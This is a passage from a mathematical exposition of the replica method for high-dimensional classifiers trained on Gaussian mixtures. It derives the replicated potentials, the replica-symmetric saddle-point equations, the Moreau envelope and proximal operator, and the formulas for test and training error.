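The probability that both vectors classify a point correctly is $1/4$ if they are perpendicular, $1/3$ if $c=1/2$ and $1/2$ if they are identical. With 100 points, a pair at $c=1/2$ is $(4/3)^{100}\approx3\times10^{12}$ times more likely than a perpendicular pair to classify them all correctly. The average of $Z^2$ therefore gives much more weight to similar replicas.

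### Replacing data points by local fields

The bracket in the replicated partition function still contains an average over a $d$-dimensional point. One first splits it by cluster, giving cluster $k$ the weight $\rho_k$. Within a cluster, the point $x$ affects the losses only through the local fields $h^a=w_a^\top x/\sqrt d$ of the $s$ replicas. For fixed weights these $rs$ numbers are jointly Gaussian, for the same reason as the local field of a single network, with

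$$\mathbb E\,h^a=m_k^a=\frac{w_a^\top\mu_k}{\sqrt d},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(h^a,h^b)=q_k^{ab}=\frac{w_a^\top\Sigma_kw_b}{d}.$$

The diagonal block $q_k^{aa}$ is the covariance of one network's local field. The block $q_k^{ab}$ with $a\neq b$ is the overlap between two networks, an $r\times r$ matrix that compares each hidden unit of one with each hidden unit of the other.

Stacking the local fields into one vector $h$, the means into $m_k$ and the blocks into an $rs\times rs$ matrix $q_k$ gives

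$$\mathbb E_{x,y}\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\int dh\;\mathcal N(h\,|\,m_k,q_k)\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell(y_k,h^a)} .$$

With four clusters, two hidden units and three replicas, an average over a thousand-dimensional input reduces to four integrals, each over six variables. This reduction is exact for every $d$.

The sum over clusters is inside the $n$-th power. At $s=1$ or $s=2$, training sets with unusual numbers of points in each cluster can therefore dominate the average. This effect disappears as $s\to0$, because each integral is then $1+s\,g_k$ to first order, for some number $g_k$, and the logarithm of the sum becomes $s\sum_k\rho_kg_k$, which weights each cluster by its probability.

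### Overlaps and their conjugate variables

Apart from the ridge penalty, the integrand now depends on the weights only through the means $m_k^a$ and the overlaps $q_k^{ab}$. We can therefore group all weights that share the same values of these quantities and integrate over those values, which requires the volume of each group.

Delta functions supply it. For one entry of an overlap,

$$1=\int dq\;d\,\delta\!\left(dq-w_a^\top\Sigma_kw_b\right),\qquad \delta(u)=\int_{i\mathbb R}\frac{d\hat q}{2\pi i}\,e^{-\hat q u}.$$

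The second formula is the Fourier representation of the delta function, with the factor $i$ absorbed into $\hat q$, so $\hat q$ runs along the imaginary axis. The variable $\hat q$ is the conjugate of $q$, and each mean $m$ likewise has a conjugate $\hat m$. This representation replaces the delta functions with exponentials whose exponents are at most quadratic in the weights, so with a ridge penalty the integral over the weights is Gaussian.

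A single weight vector with $\Sigma=I$ and no penalty shows what a conjugate variable does. The volume of vectors with $\|w\|^2=dq$ is, up to factors that do not grow exponentially,

$$\int d\hat q\,e^{-d\hat qq}\int dw\,e^{\hat q\|w\|^2}=\int d\hat q\,\exp\left\{d\left[-\hat qq+\frac12\ln\frac{\pi}{-\hat q}\right]\right\}.$$

The bracket is stationary at $\hat q=-1/(2q)$, where it equals $\frac12\ln(2\pi eq)$. The volume is therefore about $(2\pi eq)^{d/2}$, which agrees with the surface area of a sphere of radius $\sqrt{dq}$. At the stationary point, $e^{\hat q\|w\|^2}$ is proportional to a Gaussian density with variance $q$ per coordinate, so its typical vectors have the required length. The conjugate variable $\hat q$ acts as a ridge penalty whose strength is adjusted until the length condition holds.

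The integral over $\hat q$ runs parallel to the imaginary axis, but the stationary value of $\hat q$ is real. We can shift the path sideways to pass through the stationary point without changing the integral, provided the integral over the weights still converges. Loureiro notes that a careful treatment would lengthen the analysis without affecting the result.

In some models the volume has a closed form, so the conjugates are unnecessary. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, study standard Gaussian inputs and unit-length weight vectors. The volume of $s$ such vectors with overlap matrix $Q$ is $e^{\frac d2\ln\det Q}$ to leading order. A mixture with several covariances imposes $K$ different quadratic conditions on the same weights. The volume of weights that satisfy all of them usually has no closed form, so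 the conjugates remain.

### The trace, entropic and energetic potentials

With these substitutions, the replicated partition function is an integral over the means, the overlaps and their conjugates:

$$\mathbb E Z^s\;\propto\;\int dm\,dq\,d\hat m\,d\hat q\;\exp\left\{s\beta d\left(\Psi_t+\Psi_w+\alpha\Psi_y\right)\right\}.$$

The three potentials, in the notation of Cui, are

$$s\beta\Psi_t=-\sum_k\left[\sum_a\hat m_k^{a\top}m_k^a+\sum_{a\le b}\mathrm{Tr}\left(\hat q_k^{ab\top}q_k^{ab}\right)\right],$$

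$$s\beta\Psi_w=\frac1d\ln\int\prod_adw_a\,\exp\left\{-\frac{\beta\lambda}2\sum_a\|w_a\|^2+\sum_k\left[\sqrt d\sum_a\hat m_k^{a\top}w_a^\top\mu_k+\sum_{a\le b}\mathrm{Tr}\left(\hat q_k^{ab\top}w_a^\top\Sigma_kw_b\right)\right]\right\},$$

$$s\beta\Psi_y=\ln\sum_k\rho_k\int dh\,\mathcal N(h\,|\,m_k,q_k)\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell(y_k,h^a)} .$$

The trace potential $\Psi_t$ collects the products of each quantity with its conjugate. Together with the entropic potential $\Psi_w$, it measures the volume of weights that have the given means and overlaps, where the ridge penalty makes larger weights count for less. In the sphere example, $-\hat qq$ was the trace part and $\frac12\ln(\pi/(-\hat q))$ the entropic part. Neither potential depends on the loss or the number of training points.

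The energetic potential $\Psi_y$ measures how well networks with these means and overlaps fit a single training point. It depends on the loss but not on the dimension. The mixture's means $\mu_k$ and covariances $\Sigma_k$ enter only through the entropic potential.

All three terms in the exponent are proportional to $d$, each for a different reason. The delta functions fix $d$ times a quantity of order one, which gives the trace term its factor of $d$. The energetic term is a sum over $n=\alpha d$ points, each contributing an amount of order one. For the entropic term, suppose that the covariances have common eigenvectors. In terms of $\tilde w_i^a=w_a^\top e_i$, the integral over the weights then splits into $d$ separate integrals, one for each direction:

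$$\int\prod_ad\tilde w_i^a\,\exp\left\{-\frac{\beta\lambda}2\sum_a\|\tilde w_i^a\|^2+\sum_k\left[\tau_i^k\sum_a\hat m_k^{a\top}\tilde w_i^a+\gamma_i^k\sum_{a\le b}\tilde w_i^{a\top}\hat q_k^{ab}\tilde w_i^b\right]\right\}.$$

The logarithm of the full integral is a sum of $d$ terms, and $\Psi_w$ converges to an average over the distribution $\nu$ of eigenvalues and projected means. For more general covariances, one has to assume that this limit exists.

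The energetic term and the volume of weights balance only in the proportional limit. The energetic term would dominate with much more data and would drop out of the leading order with much less.

This decomposition is standard, although the names of its parts vary. Loureiro and colleagues call the energetic part the channel and the entropic part the prior. *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) calls the trace part the interaction term in its calculation for a Gaussian-mixture classifier. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) uses the same three potentials for an attention model.

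### Laplace's method

The number of means and overlaps is $K\,rs(rs+3)/2$. For four clusters and two hidden units this gives 20 at $s=1$, 56 at $s=2$ and 108 at $s=3$, with as many conjugates again. None of these numbers depends on $d$. As $d$ grows, the integral therefore concentrates around a stationary point of the exponent, and

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\ln\mathbb E Z^s=\underset{m,q,\hat m,\hat q}{\mathrm{extr}}\;s\beta\left(\Psi_t+\Psi_w+\alpha\Psi_y\right).$$

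Gardner's problem with two replicas has only one free overlap, the cosine $c$. The volume of pairs with that cosine is $e^{\frac d2\ln(1-c^2)}$, since $1-c^2$ is the determinant of their overlap matrix. The exponent per dimension is then

$$\alpha\ln\left(\frac14+\frac{\arcsin c}{2\pi}\right)+\frac12\ln(1-c^2).$$

The data give more weight to pairs of similar vectors, but perpendicular pairs are far more numerous. At $\alpha=1$ the two effects balance at $c\approx0.44$, where the exponent is $-1.239$. At $c=0$ it is $-1.386$, which corresponds to $(\mathbb E Z)^2$. For $d=100$, the average of $Z^2$ is therefore roughly two million times the square of the average of $Z$, so $Z$ varies enormously between training sets.

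The notation "extr" stands for a stationary point, which need not be a maximum. In the sphere example, the exponent has a maximum at the stationary $\hat q$ along the path of integration but a minimum along the real axis. Montanari and Zhou maximise over overlap matrices for whole numbers $s$, but this becomes a minimisation as $s\to0$. One sign of this change is that the number of pairs of replicas, $s(s-1)/2$, is negative for $s$ between 0 and 1.

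Combining Laplace's method with the replica identity gives the free energy at zero temperature:

$$f=-\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\lim_{s\to0}\;\mathrm{extr}\left(\Psi_t+\Psi_w+\alpha\Psi_y\right).$$

One cannot yet take the limit in $s$, because the unknowns include matrices with $rs$ rows, and a matrix cannot have a fractional number of rows. The usual approach is to assume a simple pattern for the overlaps, such as replica symmetry, so that $s$ enters the potentials as a parameter that can take non-integer values.

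### The steps that are not rigorous

According to Loureiro, one can justify most of the manipulations with additional work. The exceptions are taking $d$ to infinity before $s$ goes to zero, and applying a formula for whole numbers $s$ to values near $s=0$.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The identity for the average of $\ln Z$ | Exact |
| Replicated partition function, clusters and local fields | Exact at every $d$ for whole numbers $s$ |
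| Delta functions and conjugate variables | Exact, with care over the path of integration |
| Laplace's method at a fixed whole number $s$ | Provable with more work, if the entropic potential has a limit |
| Taking $d\to\infty$ before $s\to0$ | **Not rigorous** |
| Continuing from whole numbers $s$ to $s=0$ | **Not rigorous** |

The free energy is defined with the opposite order of limits, $s\to0$ at fixed $d$ and then $d\to\infty$. The order makes no difference if the tails of $\ln Z$ are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $Cd$. In that case $\frac1{sd}\ln\mathbb E Z^s$ exceeds $\frac1d\mathbb E\ln Z$ by at most $Cs/2$ at every $d$, so the excess vanishes with $s$ in either order. The 100 random factors behave this way. The logarithm of their product has variance 12, and the excess at $s=0.1$ is 0.6, which is half of $0.1\times12$.

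The calculation also takes $\beta\to\infty$ after $d\to\infty$. *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* lists this exchange of limits among its assumptions. For losses with bounded curvature, the exchange matters little because using a finite $\beta$ gives an error of order $\ln\beta/\beta$ at every $d$.

The continuation in $s$ is harder to justify, and Montanari and Zhou call it the critical step. A function's values at whole numbers do not in general determine its values elsewhere. For example, adding $\sin(\pi s)$ to $\mathbb E Z^s$ changes none of the values at whole numbers but increases the slope at $s=0$ by $\pi$. The method takes this slope as the average of $\ln Z$, so the computed average would also increase by $\pi$.

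Carlson's theorem excludes such additions for functions that are analytic when $s$ has a positive real part and grow more slowly than $e^{\pi|s|}$. *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (2015) uses it to prove uniqueness in one spin-glass model of finite size, after multiplying $Z$ by a constant that keeps its moments small. The same rescaling works for a network with a non-negative loss and a ridge penalty. Its partition function never exceeds $C=(2\pi/\beta\lambda)^{rd/2}$, so the moments of $Z/C$ are at most 1 in absolute value. At finite $d$, the moments at whole-number $s$ therefore determine all the others.

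Unfortunately, the replica method continues the formula after taking $d$ to infinity, and the limit can lose its analyticity. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (2008) separates this problem from that of uniqueness. An artificial example shows the difference. Let $Z=e^{2d}$ with probability $e^{-d}$ and $Z=1$ otherwise, so that

$$\frac1d\ln\mathbb E Z^s=\frac1d\ln\left(1-e^{-d}+e^{(2s-1)d}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\max(0,\,2s-1).$$

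At $s=1,2,3,\dots$ the limit lies on the line $2s-1$. Continuing that line to $s=0$ gives a slope of 2, but the true value of $\frac1d\mathbb E\ln Z$ tends to 0. The limits in $s$ and $d$ commute here, and the moments at finite $d$ are smooth. The continuation fails because the limit has a corner at $s=1/2$, which one cannot detect from its values at integer $s$. In this case one can spot the mistake, because $2s-1$ equals $-1$ at $s=0$, whereas $\mathbb E Z^0=1$ requires the limit to be 0 there.

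A similar failure occurs in the random energy model, a simplified spin glass with random energy levels. *Exact Analytic Continuation with Respect to the Replica Number* derives the moments of a discrete version exactly, for any size and any $s$ with positive real part. At low temperature, and for some parameter values, the infinite system has a phase transition at a critical $s$ between 0 and 1, so continuing from whole-number $s$ after taking the infinite-size limit gives the wrong answer. Accounting for the statistics of the lowest energy level corrects the calculation and gives a solution with replica symmetry breaking.

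In other models the continuation works. Shinzato (2016), in *Validation of the Replica Trick for Simple Models*, tested it on several solvable models, obtained positive results and proposed that it is a robust procedure. A check is also possible for a Gaussian mixture with two clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$. The rule that averages the training points, each multiplied by its label, minimises the risk with the linear loss $\ell(y,h)=-yh$. Every integral is then Gaussian, and for any $d$

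$$\frac1{sd}\ln\mathbb E Z^s=\frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{\beta\lambda}-\frac1{2s}\ln\left(1-\frac{s\alpha\beta}{\lambda}\right)+\frac{\beta\alpha^2\|\mu\|^2}{2\lambda\left(1-s\alpha\beta/\lambda\right)} .$$

As $s\to0$ and then $\beta\to\infty$, this gives $f=-\alpha(1+\alpha\|\mu\|^2)/(2\lambda)$, which agrees with a direct calculation of the minimal risk. The formula requires $s\alpha\beta<\lambda$. Because the linear loss has no lower bound, even the first moment is infinite at low temperature, but the formula is still correct near $s=0$.

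The continuation has no general proof. *Analysis of Sparse Recovery Algorithms via the Replica Method* (2022) calls the assumption "replica continuity" and describes its proof as an open problem, although the available results support the assumption. Simplifying the potentials requires the same assumption because, as Cui points out, the formulas for the inverse and determinant of the covariance matrix of the local fields come from matrix identities for whole numbers $s$, and the calculation then uses them as $s\to0$. For convex losses, the theorem of Loureiro and colleagues gives the same final equations without replicas, so in this case the result does not depend on either unproved step.

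## From the replicated average to the saddle-point equations

The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which gives every overlap matrix a simple block pattern in which $s$ appears as an ordinary number that can be taken to zero.

### The replica-symmetric ansatz

Renumbering the replicas leaves the replicated partition function unchanged. The replica-symmetric ansatz assumes that the dominant stationary point has the same symmetry, so that

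$$m_k^a=m_k,\qquad q_k^{ab}=q_k+V_k\,\delta_{ab}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the overlap between two different replicas, and $q_k+V_k$ is the overlap of a replica with itself. On a new point from cluster $k$, the local fields of two replicas differ by a zero-mean Gaussian vector with covariance $2V_k$, so $V_k$ measures the spread between replicas. This spread vanishes at zero temperature, where $q_k$ becomes the covariance $\hat w^\top\Sigma_k\hat w/d$ of the trained network's local field.

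The conjugate variables follow the same pattern, with $\hat m_k^a=\hat m_k$, $\hat q_k^{ab}=\hat q_k$ for $a\neq b$, and $\hat q_k^{aa}=\tfrac12(\hat q_k-\hat V_k)$. The choice for the diagonal looks odd, but it simplifies the quadratic terms in the weights:

$$\sum_{a\le b}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat q_k^{ab\top}w_a^\top\Sigma_kw_b\big)=-\frac12\sum_a\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat V_kw_a^\top\Sigma_kw_a\big)+\frac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat q_kW^\top\Sigma_kW\big),\qquad W=\sum_aw_a .$$

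Only the last term couples different replicas. For four clusters and two hidden units, the ansatz reduces the 216 unknowns at $s=3$ to 64, and this number does not depend on $s$.

For a convex loss with a ridge penalty, the ansatz is easy to justify because the risk has a single minimum, so at low temperature all replicas lie close to the same $\hat w$. For other problems, as Cui notes, the ansatz remains an assumption, although its predictions have agreed well with simulations in most of the models studied.

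Exchanging two hidden units with equal output weights leaves the risk unchanged. Each minimum therefore has up to $r!$ copies, and the overlap between two replicas depends on which copies they occupy. Restricting all replicas to one copy changes $\ln Z$ by at most $\ln r!$, which is negligible compared with $d$, so the copies do not affect the result. Replica symmetry truly fails when the risk has many low minima that are not related by such exchanges.

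### Separating the replicas

Under the ansatz, one can write the local fields of the $s$ replicas on a point from cluster $k$ as

$$h^a=\omega_k+V_k^{1/2}z^a,\qquad \omega_k=m_k+q_k^{1/2}\xi,$$

where $\xi,z^1,\dots,z^s$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors with $r$ entries. All replicas share $\xi$, and once $\xi$ is fixed they are independent. The average over one data point therefore becomes

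$$\mathbb E_{x,y}\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell}=\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[g_k(\omega_k)^s\big],\qquad g_k(\omega)=\int dh\,\mathcal N(h\,|\,\omega,V_k)\,e^{-\beta\ell(y_k,h)} .$$

The number of replicas is now just an exponent. For small $s$, $g^s\approx1+s\ln g$, so the energetic potential is

$$\beta\Psi_y=\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi\ln g_k(\omega_k).$$

Cui and Loureiro and colleagues obtain the same formula by inverting the covariance matrix of the local fields and expanding its determinant. With one hidden unit, the determinant is $V^{s-1}(V+sq)$, and its logarithm is $s(\ln V+q/V)$ to first order in $s$. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), a study of training on the hardest examples, uses a similar expansion. Using the shared Gaussian avoids this algebra but still requires the unproved continuation in $s$.

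The coupling between the weights of different replicas requires one more step, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation. It rests on the identity

$$e^{x^2/2}=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\,e^{\eta x},$$

which replaces the square of a sum with a term linear in the sum, at the cost of an extra Gaussian variable. Consider one common eigenvector of the covariances, with eigenvalues $\gamma_j$ and rescaled mean projections $\tau_j$. The integral over the replicas' weights along this direction becomes

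$$\mathbb E_\eta\left[\int d\tilde w\,\exp\Big\{-\tfrac12\tilde w^\top B\tilde w+(S+\eta)^\top\tilde w\Big\}\right]^s,$$

$$B=\beta\lambda I+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat V_j,\qquad S=\sum_j\tau_j\hat m_j,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N\Big(0,\sum_j\gamma_j\hat q_j\Big).$$

Again $s$ is only an exponent. The remaining integral is Gaussian, and averaging its logarithm over $\eta$ and over directions gives, up to a constant,

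$$\beta\Psi_w=\frac12\,\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\mathrm{Tr}\,B^{-1}\Big(SS^\top+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat q_j\Big)-\ln\det B\Big].$$

The trace potential needs no integration. Keeping the terms of first order in $s$ leaves

$$\beta\Psi_t=\sum_k\Big[-\hat m_k^\top m_k+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat V_kq_k)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat q_kV_k)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat V_kV_k)\Big].$$

### The zero-temperature limit

As $\beta$ grows, some of these quantities shrink and others diverge, so one first has to extract the right power of $\beta$ from each. The covariance of the Gibbs measure around $\hat w$ is proportional to $1/\beta$, and so is $V_k$. In $B$, the matrices $\hat V_j$ add to $\beta\lambda$ and must grow like $\beta$ to have any effect. The vectors $S$ and $\eta$ must also grow like $\beta$ to shift the weights by an amount of order one. This makes $\hat m_k$ of order $\beta$ and $\hat q_k$, which sets the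 variance of $\eta$, of order $\beta^2$. One therefore substitutes

$$V_k\to\frac{V_k}{\beta},\qquad \hat V_k\to\beta\hat V_k,\qquad \hat m_k\to\beta\hat m_k,\qquad \hat q_k\to\beta^2\hat q_k,$$

and leaves $m_k$ and $q_k$ alone. From here on, the symbols denote the rescaled quantities.

The same powers appear in many related calculations. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) lists them for linear classifiers trained on perturbed inputs, where an additional norm of the weights keeps its scale and its conjugate grows like $\beta$. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) and *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), which both analyze autoencoders, also rescale the spread and then take the same limit.

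After division by $\beta$, the term $\mathrm{Tr}(\hat V_kV_k)$ is of order $1/\beta$ and the log-determinant is of order $\ln\beta/\beta$, so both disappear. The entropic potential becomes

$$\Psi_w=\frac12\,\mathbb E_\nu\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[A\Big(SS^\top+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat q_j\Big)\Big],\qquad A=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat V_j\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the energetic potential, the Gaussian density inside $g_k$ now has covariance $V_k/\beta$. Its exponent is therefore proportional to $\beta$, like that of the loss, and the smallest value of their sum dominates the integral over $h$:

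$$-\frac1\beta\ln g_k(\omega)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal M_k(\omega)=\min_{h\in\mathbb R^r}\Big\{\ell(y_k,h)+\tfrac12(h-\omega)^\top V_k^{-1}(h-\omega)\Big\}.$$

### The Moreau envelope and the proximal operator

The minimum $\mathcal M_k(\omega)$ is the Moreau envelope of the loss. The proximal operator maps $\omega$ to the minimiser $p_k(\omega)$, called the proximal point. It lowers the loss by moving the local field away from $\omega$, but the penalty grows with the size of the move, and grows faster when $V_k$ is small.

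*Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) describes the envelope as a smoothed version of the original function with the same minimiser. For example, the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yh)$ has a corner at $yh=1$. For $y=1$, its envelope replaces the corner with the parabola $(1-\omega)^2/(2V)$ between $\omega=1-V$ and $\omega=1$.

At finite temperature, $-\frac1\beta\ln g_k$ is what *Convergence of zeroth-order proximal point algorithms in the high-temperature regime* (2026) calls the soft Moreau envelope. For the square loss with one unit and $y=1$, it equals

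$$\frac{(1-\omega)^2}{2(1+V)}+\frac{\ln(1+V)}{2\beta}.$$

The first term is the ordinary envelope. At $V=1$ and $\beta=100$, the second is only about 0.0035.

The table gives the proximal point for a linear classifier and a data point with label $y=1$. The last column uses $\omega=-0.5$, which is on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and $V=1$.

| Loss | Proximal point | Value at $\omega=-0.5$, $V=1$ |
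|---|---|---|
| Linear, $-h$ | $\omega+V$ | 0.5 |
| Square, $(1-h)^2/2$ | $(\omega+V)/(1+V)$ | 0.25 |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-h)$ | $\omega+V$ if $\omega<1-V$; 1 if $1-V\le\omega\le1$; $\omega$ if $\omega>1$ | 0.5 |
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-h})$ | Solution of $h=\omega+V/(1+e^h)$ | 0 |

The proximal point has a concrete meaning, which one can find by leaving out a training point. Suppose that a linear classifier has been trained on all the data except one point $x$ from cluster $k$, on which its local field is $\omega$. The weights do not depend on $x$, so $\omega$ is Gaussian with mean $m_k$ and variance $q_k$. Now add $x$ to the training set. Shifting the weights by $\delta$ raises the rest of the risk by about $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The cheapest shift that changes the field from $\omega$ to $h$ costs

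$$\frac{(h-\omega)^2}{2\,x^\top H^{-1}x/d},\qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{x^\top H^{-1}x}{d}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_kH^{-1})}{d}=V_k .$$

Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the loss on the new point, which is the minimisation that defines the envelope. Training on the point therefore changes its local field from $\omega$ to $p_k(\omega)$. The rescaled spread $V_k$ measures how easily a single point can change its own field.

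The problem reduces from $rd$ dimensions to $r$ because all the other training points affect the local field of a given point only through the Gaussian variable $\omega_k$ and the matrix $V_k$. For any $d$, one therefore minimises over the $r$ entries of $h$ and averages over the $r$ entries of $\xi$.

If the loss is not convex in $h$, the minimisation can have several local minima, and the calculation needs the lowest. The proximal point may then jump as $\omega$ varies. For one hidden unit with activation $|h|$, square loss and label 1, the proximal point is $(\omega+V)/(1+V)$ for positive $\omega$ and $(\omega-V)/(1+V)$ for negative $\omega$, so it jumps by $2V/(1+V)$ at $\omega=0$. Such a jump contributes to the averages below and is also a sign that replica symmetry may fail.

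### The saddle-point equations

Collecting the three potentials gives the free energy at zero temperature:

$$f=\mathrm{extr}\Big\{\sum_k\Big[\hat m_k^\top m_k+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat q_kV_k)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat V_kq_k)\Big]-\tfrac12\mathbb E_\nu\mathrm{Tr}\Big[A\Big(SS^\top+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat q_j\Big)\Big]+\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E_\xi\mathcal M_k(\omega_k)\Big\}.$$

At the extremum, the derivative with respect to each variable is zero. The derivatives of the envelope are simple because $p_k$ already minimises the expression in braces, so its own movement contributes nothing to first order. With

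$$f_k=V_k^{-1}\big(p_k(\omega_k)-\omega_k\big),$$

they are

$$\nabla_\omega\mathcal M_k=-f_k,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal M_k}{\partial V_k}=-\frac12f_kf_k^\top .$$

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) uses the first of these, an instance of the envelope theorem, to write its saddle-point equations in terms of the proximal operator. Taking the derivative with respect to $q_k$ also requires the fact that the derivative of a function's Gaussian average with respect to the covariance is half the average of the function's second derivative.

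Setting the derivatives with respect to $m_k$, $V_k$ and $q_k$ to zero gives the conjugate variables:

$$\boxed{\;\hat m_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi[f_k],\qquad \hat q_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi[f_kf_k^\top],\qquad \hat V_k=-\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi[\nabla_\omega f_k]\;}$$

The derivatives with respect to $\hat q_k$, $\hat m_k$ and $\hat V_k$ give the other half:

$$\boxed{\;V_k=\mathbb E_\nu[\gamma_kA],\qquad m_k=\mathbb E_\nu[\tau_kAS],\qquad q_k=\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\gamma_kA\Big(SS^\top+\sum_j\gamma_j\hat q_j\Big)A\Big]\;}$$

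In these equations, $f_k$ is the force that one training point exerts on its own local field. For a differentiable loss it equals $-\nabla\ell(y_k,p_k)$, so it is large only for points that the trained network fits badly. The factor $\alpha\rho_k$ is the number of training points in cluster $k$ divided by the dimension.

The vector $\hat m_k$ sums these forces and measures how strongly cluster $k$ pulls the hidden units towards its mean. The matrix $\hat q_k$ sums their squares. Each training point also pulls the weights along its own random deviation from the mean. Because the sample is finite, these pulls do not cancel, and they leave noise in the weights with a variance set by $\hat q_k$.

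The matrix $\hat V_k$ measures how much the data resist a change in the weights. For a smooth loss with second-derivative matrix $\ell''$ at the proximal point,

$$\hat V_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[(I+\ell''V_k)^{-1}\ell''\big],$$

so it is an average curvature of the loss, reduced because the field can give way. Loureiro and colleagues found this form numerically more stable for the cross-entropy loss than one that requires inverting $q_k$. When the proximal point jumps, however, one needs the form with the inverse, $\hat V_k=-\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi[f_k\xi^\top]\,q_k^{-1/2}$, which involves no derivative. In the example with activation $|h|$, take $m_k=0$ and $q_k=1$. Differentiating $f_k$ on either side of the jump and ignoring the jump itself gives $\hat V_k=\alpha\rho_k/(1+V_k)$, which is about five times too large.

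The second set of equations describes the weights. Along a direction with eigenvalues $\gamma$ and projections $\tau$, the integral over $\tilde w$ concentrates at

$$\tilde w=A(S+\eta).$$

The vector $S$ is the signal from the cluster means, $\eta$ is the noise from the finite sample, and $A$ is the inverse of the total stiffness, which combines the ridge penalty with the curvature of the loss. Substituting this $\tilde w$ into the definitions $m_k=\mathbb E[\tau_k\tilde w]$ and $q_k=\mathbb E[\gamma_k\tilde w\tilde w^\top]$ reproduces two of the three equations. $A$ appears twice in the equation for $q_k$ because $q_k$ is quadratic in the weights. The third equation, for $V_k$, contains no signal or noise because it describes only how far the weights move under a small force.

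The two sets have separate inputs. The loss, the activation, the output weights and the labels enter only the equations for the conjugates, through the proximal operator. The means, the covariances and the penalty enter only the equations for $V_k$, $m_k$ and $q_k$. A different penalty replaces $A(S+\eta)$ with the minimiser of

$$\text{penalty}(\tilde w)+\tfrac12\tilde w^\top\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\hat V_j\Big)\tilde w-(S+\eta)^\top\tilde w,$$

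which is itself a proximal point. For an absolute-value penalty on a linear classifier, it sets every weight with $|S+\eta|<\lambda$ to zero.

Some published versions of these equations contain misprints. Cui's list of saddle-point equations has only one factor $A$ in $q_k$, but both factors appear later in the same review, in the equations that track the iterative algorithm GAMP. Loureiro and colleagues reverse the signs of the terms $\hat V_kq_k$ and $\hat q_kV_k$ in the free energy. One of their versions of the $q_k$ equation also places $A^2$ on one side, which is correct for a single unit but not for non-commuting matrices. If the hidden units have unpenalised biases $b$, then $b$ is added to $\omega_k$ and the equations gain the condition $\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E[f_k]=0$. Loureiro and colleagues have $V_kf_k$ in place of $f_k$, which makes no difference when all the $V_k$ are equal.

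The linear loss $\ell=-yh$ provides a check that needs no computer. For two equally likely clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$, the force is $f_k=y_k$ whatever the value of $\omega$. Hence $\hat m_k=\alpha y_k/2$, $\hat q_k=\alpha/2$ and $\hat V_k=0$, which gives $A=1/\lambda$ and $S=\alpha\tau$, with $\tau$ the projection of $\mu$. The second set of equations then yields, for the cluster with label $+1$,

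$$V=\frac1\lambda,\qquad m=\frac{\alpha\|\mu\|^2}{\lambda},\qquad q=\frac{\alpha^2\|\mu\|^2+\alpha}{\lambda^2}.$$

The ratio $m/\sqrt q$ equals $\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+1/\alpha}$, which agrees with the direct calculation of the test error for the rule that averages the labelled training points. Inserting these values into the free energy gives $-\alpha(1+\alpha\|\mu\|^2)/(2\lambda)$, which also matches the earlier result.

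### Test error, training loss and training error

Write $F(h)=\sum_ja_j\sigma(h_j)$ for the network's output at local field $h$. A test point played no part in training, so its local field is distributed as $\omega_k$. A training point's field has already moved to the proximal point. The three error formulas are therefore

$$\epsilon_g=\sum_k\rho_k\Pr_\xi\big[y_kF(\omega_k)<0\big],$$

$$\epsilon_t=\sum_k\rho_k\Pr_\xi\big[y_kF(p_k(\omega_k))<0\big],\qquad \epsilon_\ell=\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[\ell(y_k,p_k(\omega_k))\big].$$

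We get $\epsilon_g$ by substituting the values of $m_k$ and $q_k$ that training produces into the formula derived earlier, which holds for any weights independent of the test point.

The training formulas follow from perturbing the loss in the free energy. We replace the loss with $\ell+t\varphi$, where $\varphi(y,h)$ is any smooth function and $t$ is small. Since $\hat w$ minimises the risk, its shift has no first-order effect, and the minimal risk per dimension changes at the rate $\alpha$ times the average of $\varphi$ over the training points. In the replica formula, $f$ is stationary in all the summary statistics, so only its explicit dependence on $t$ contributes to the first-order change, and the rate is $\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E[\varphi(y_k,p_k)]$. The two rates must agree, so the training average of $\varphi$ is $\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E[\varphi(y_k,p_k)]$. Choosing $\varphi=\ell$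 gives the training loss, and letting $\varphi$ approach the function that equals 1 on misclassified points and 0 elsewhere gives the training error, provided the proximal point has zero probability of lying exactly on the decision boundary.

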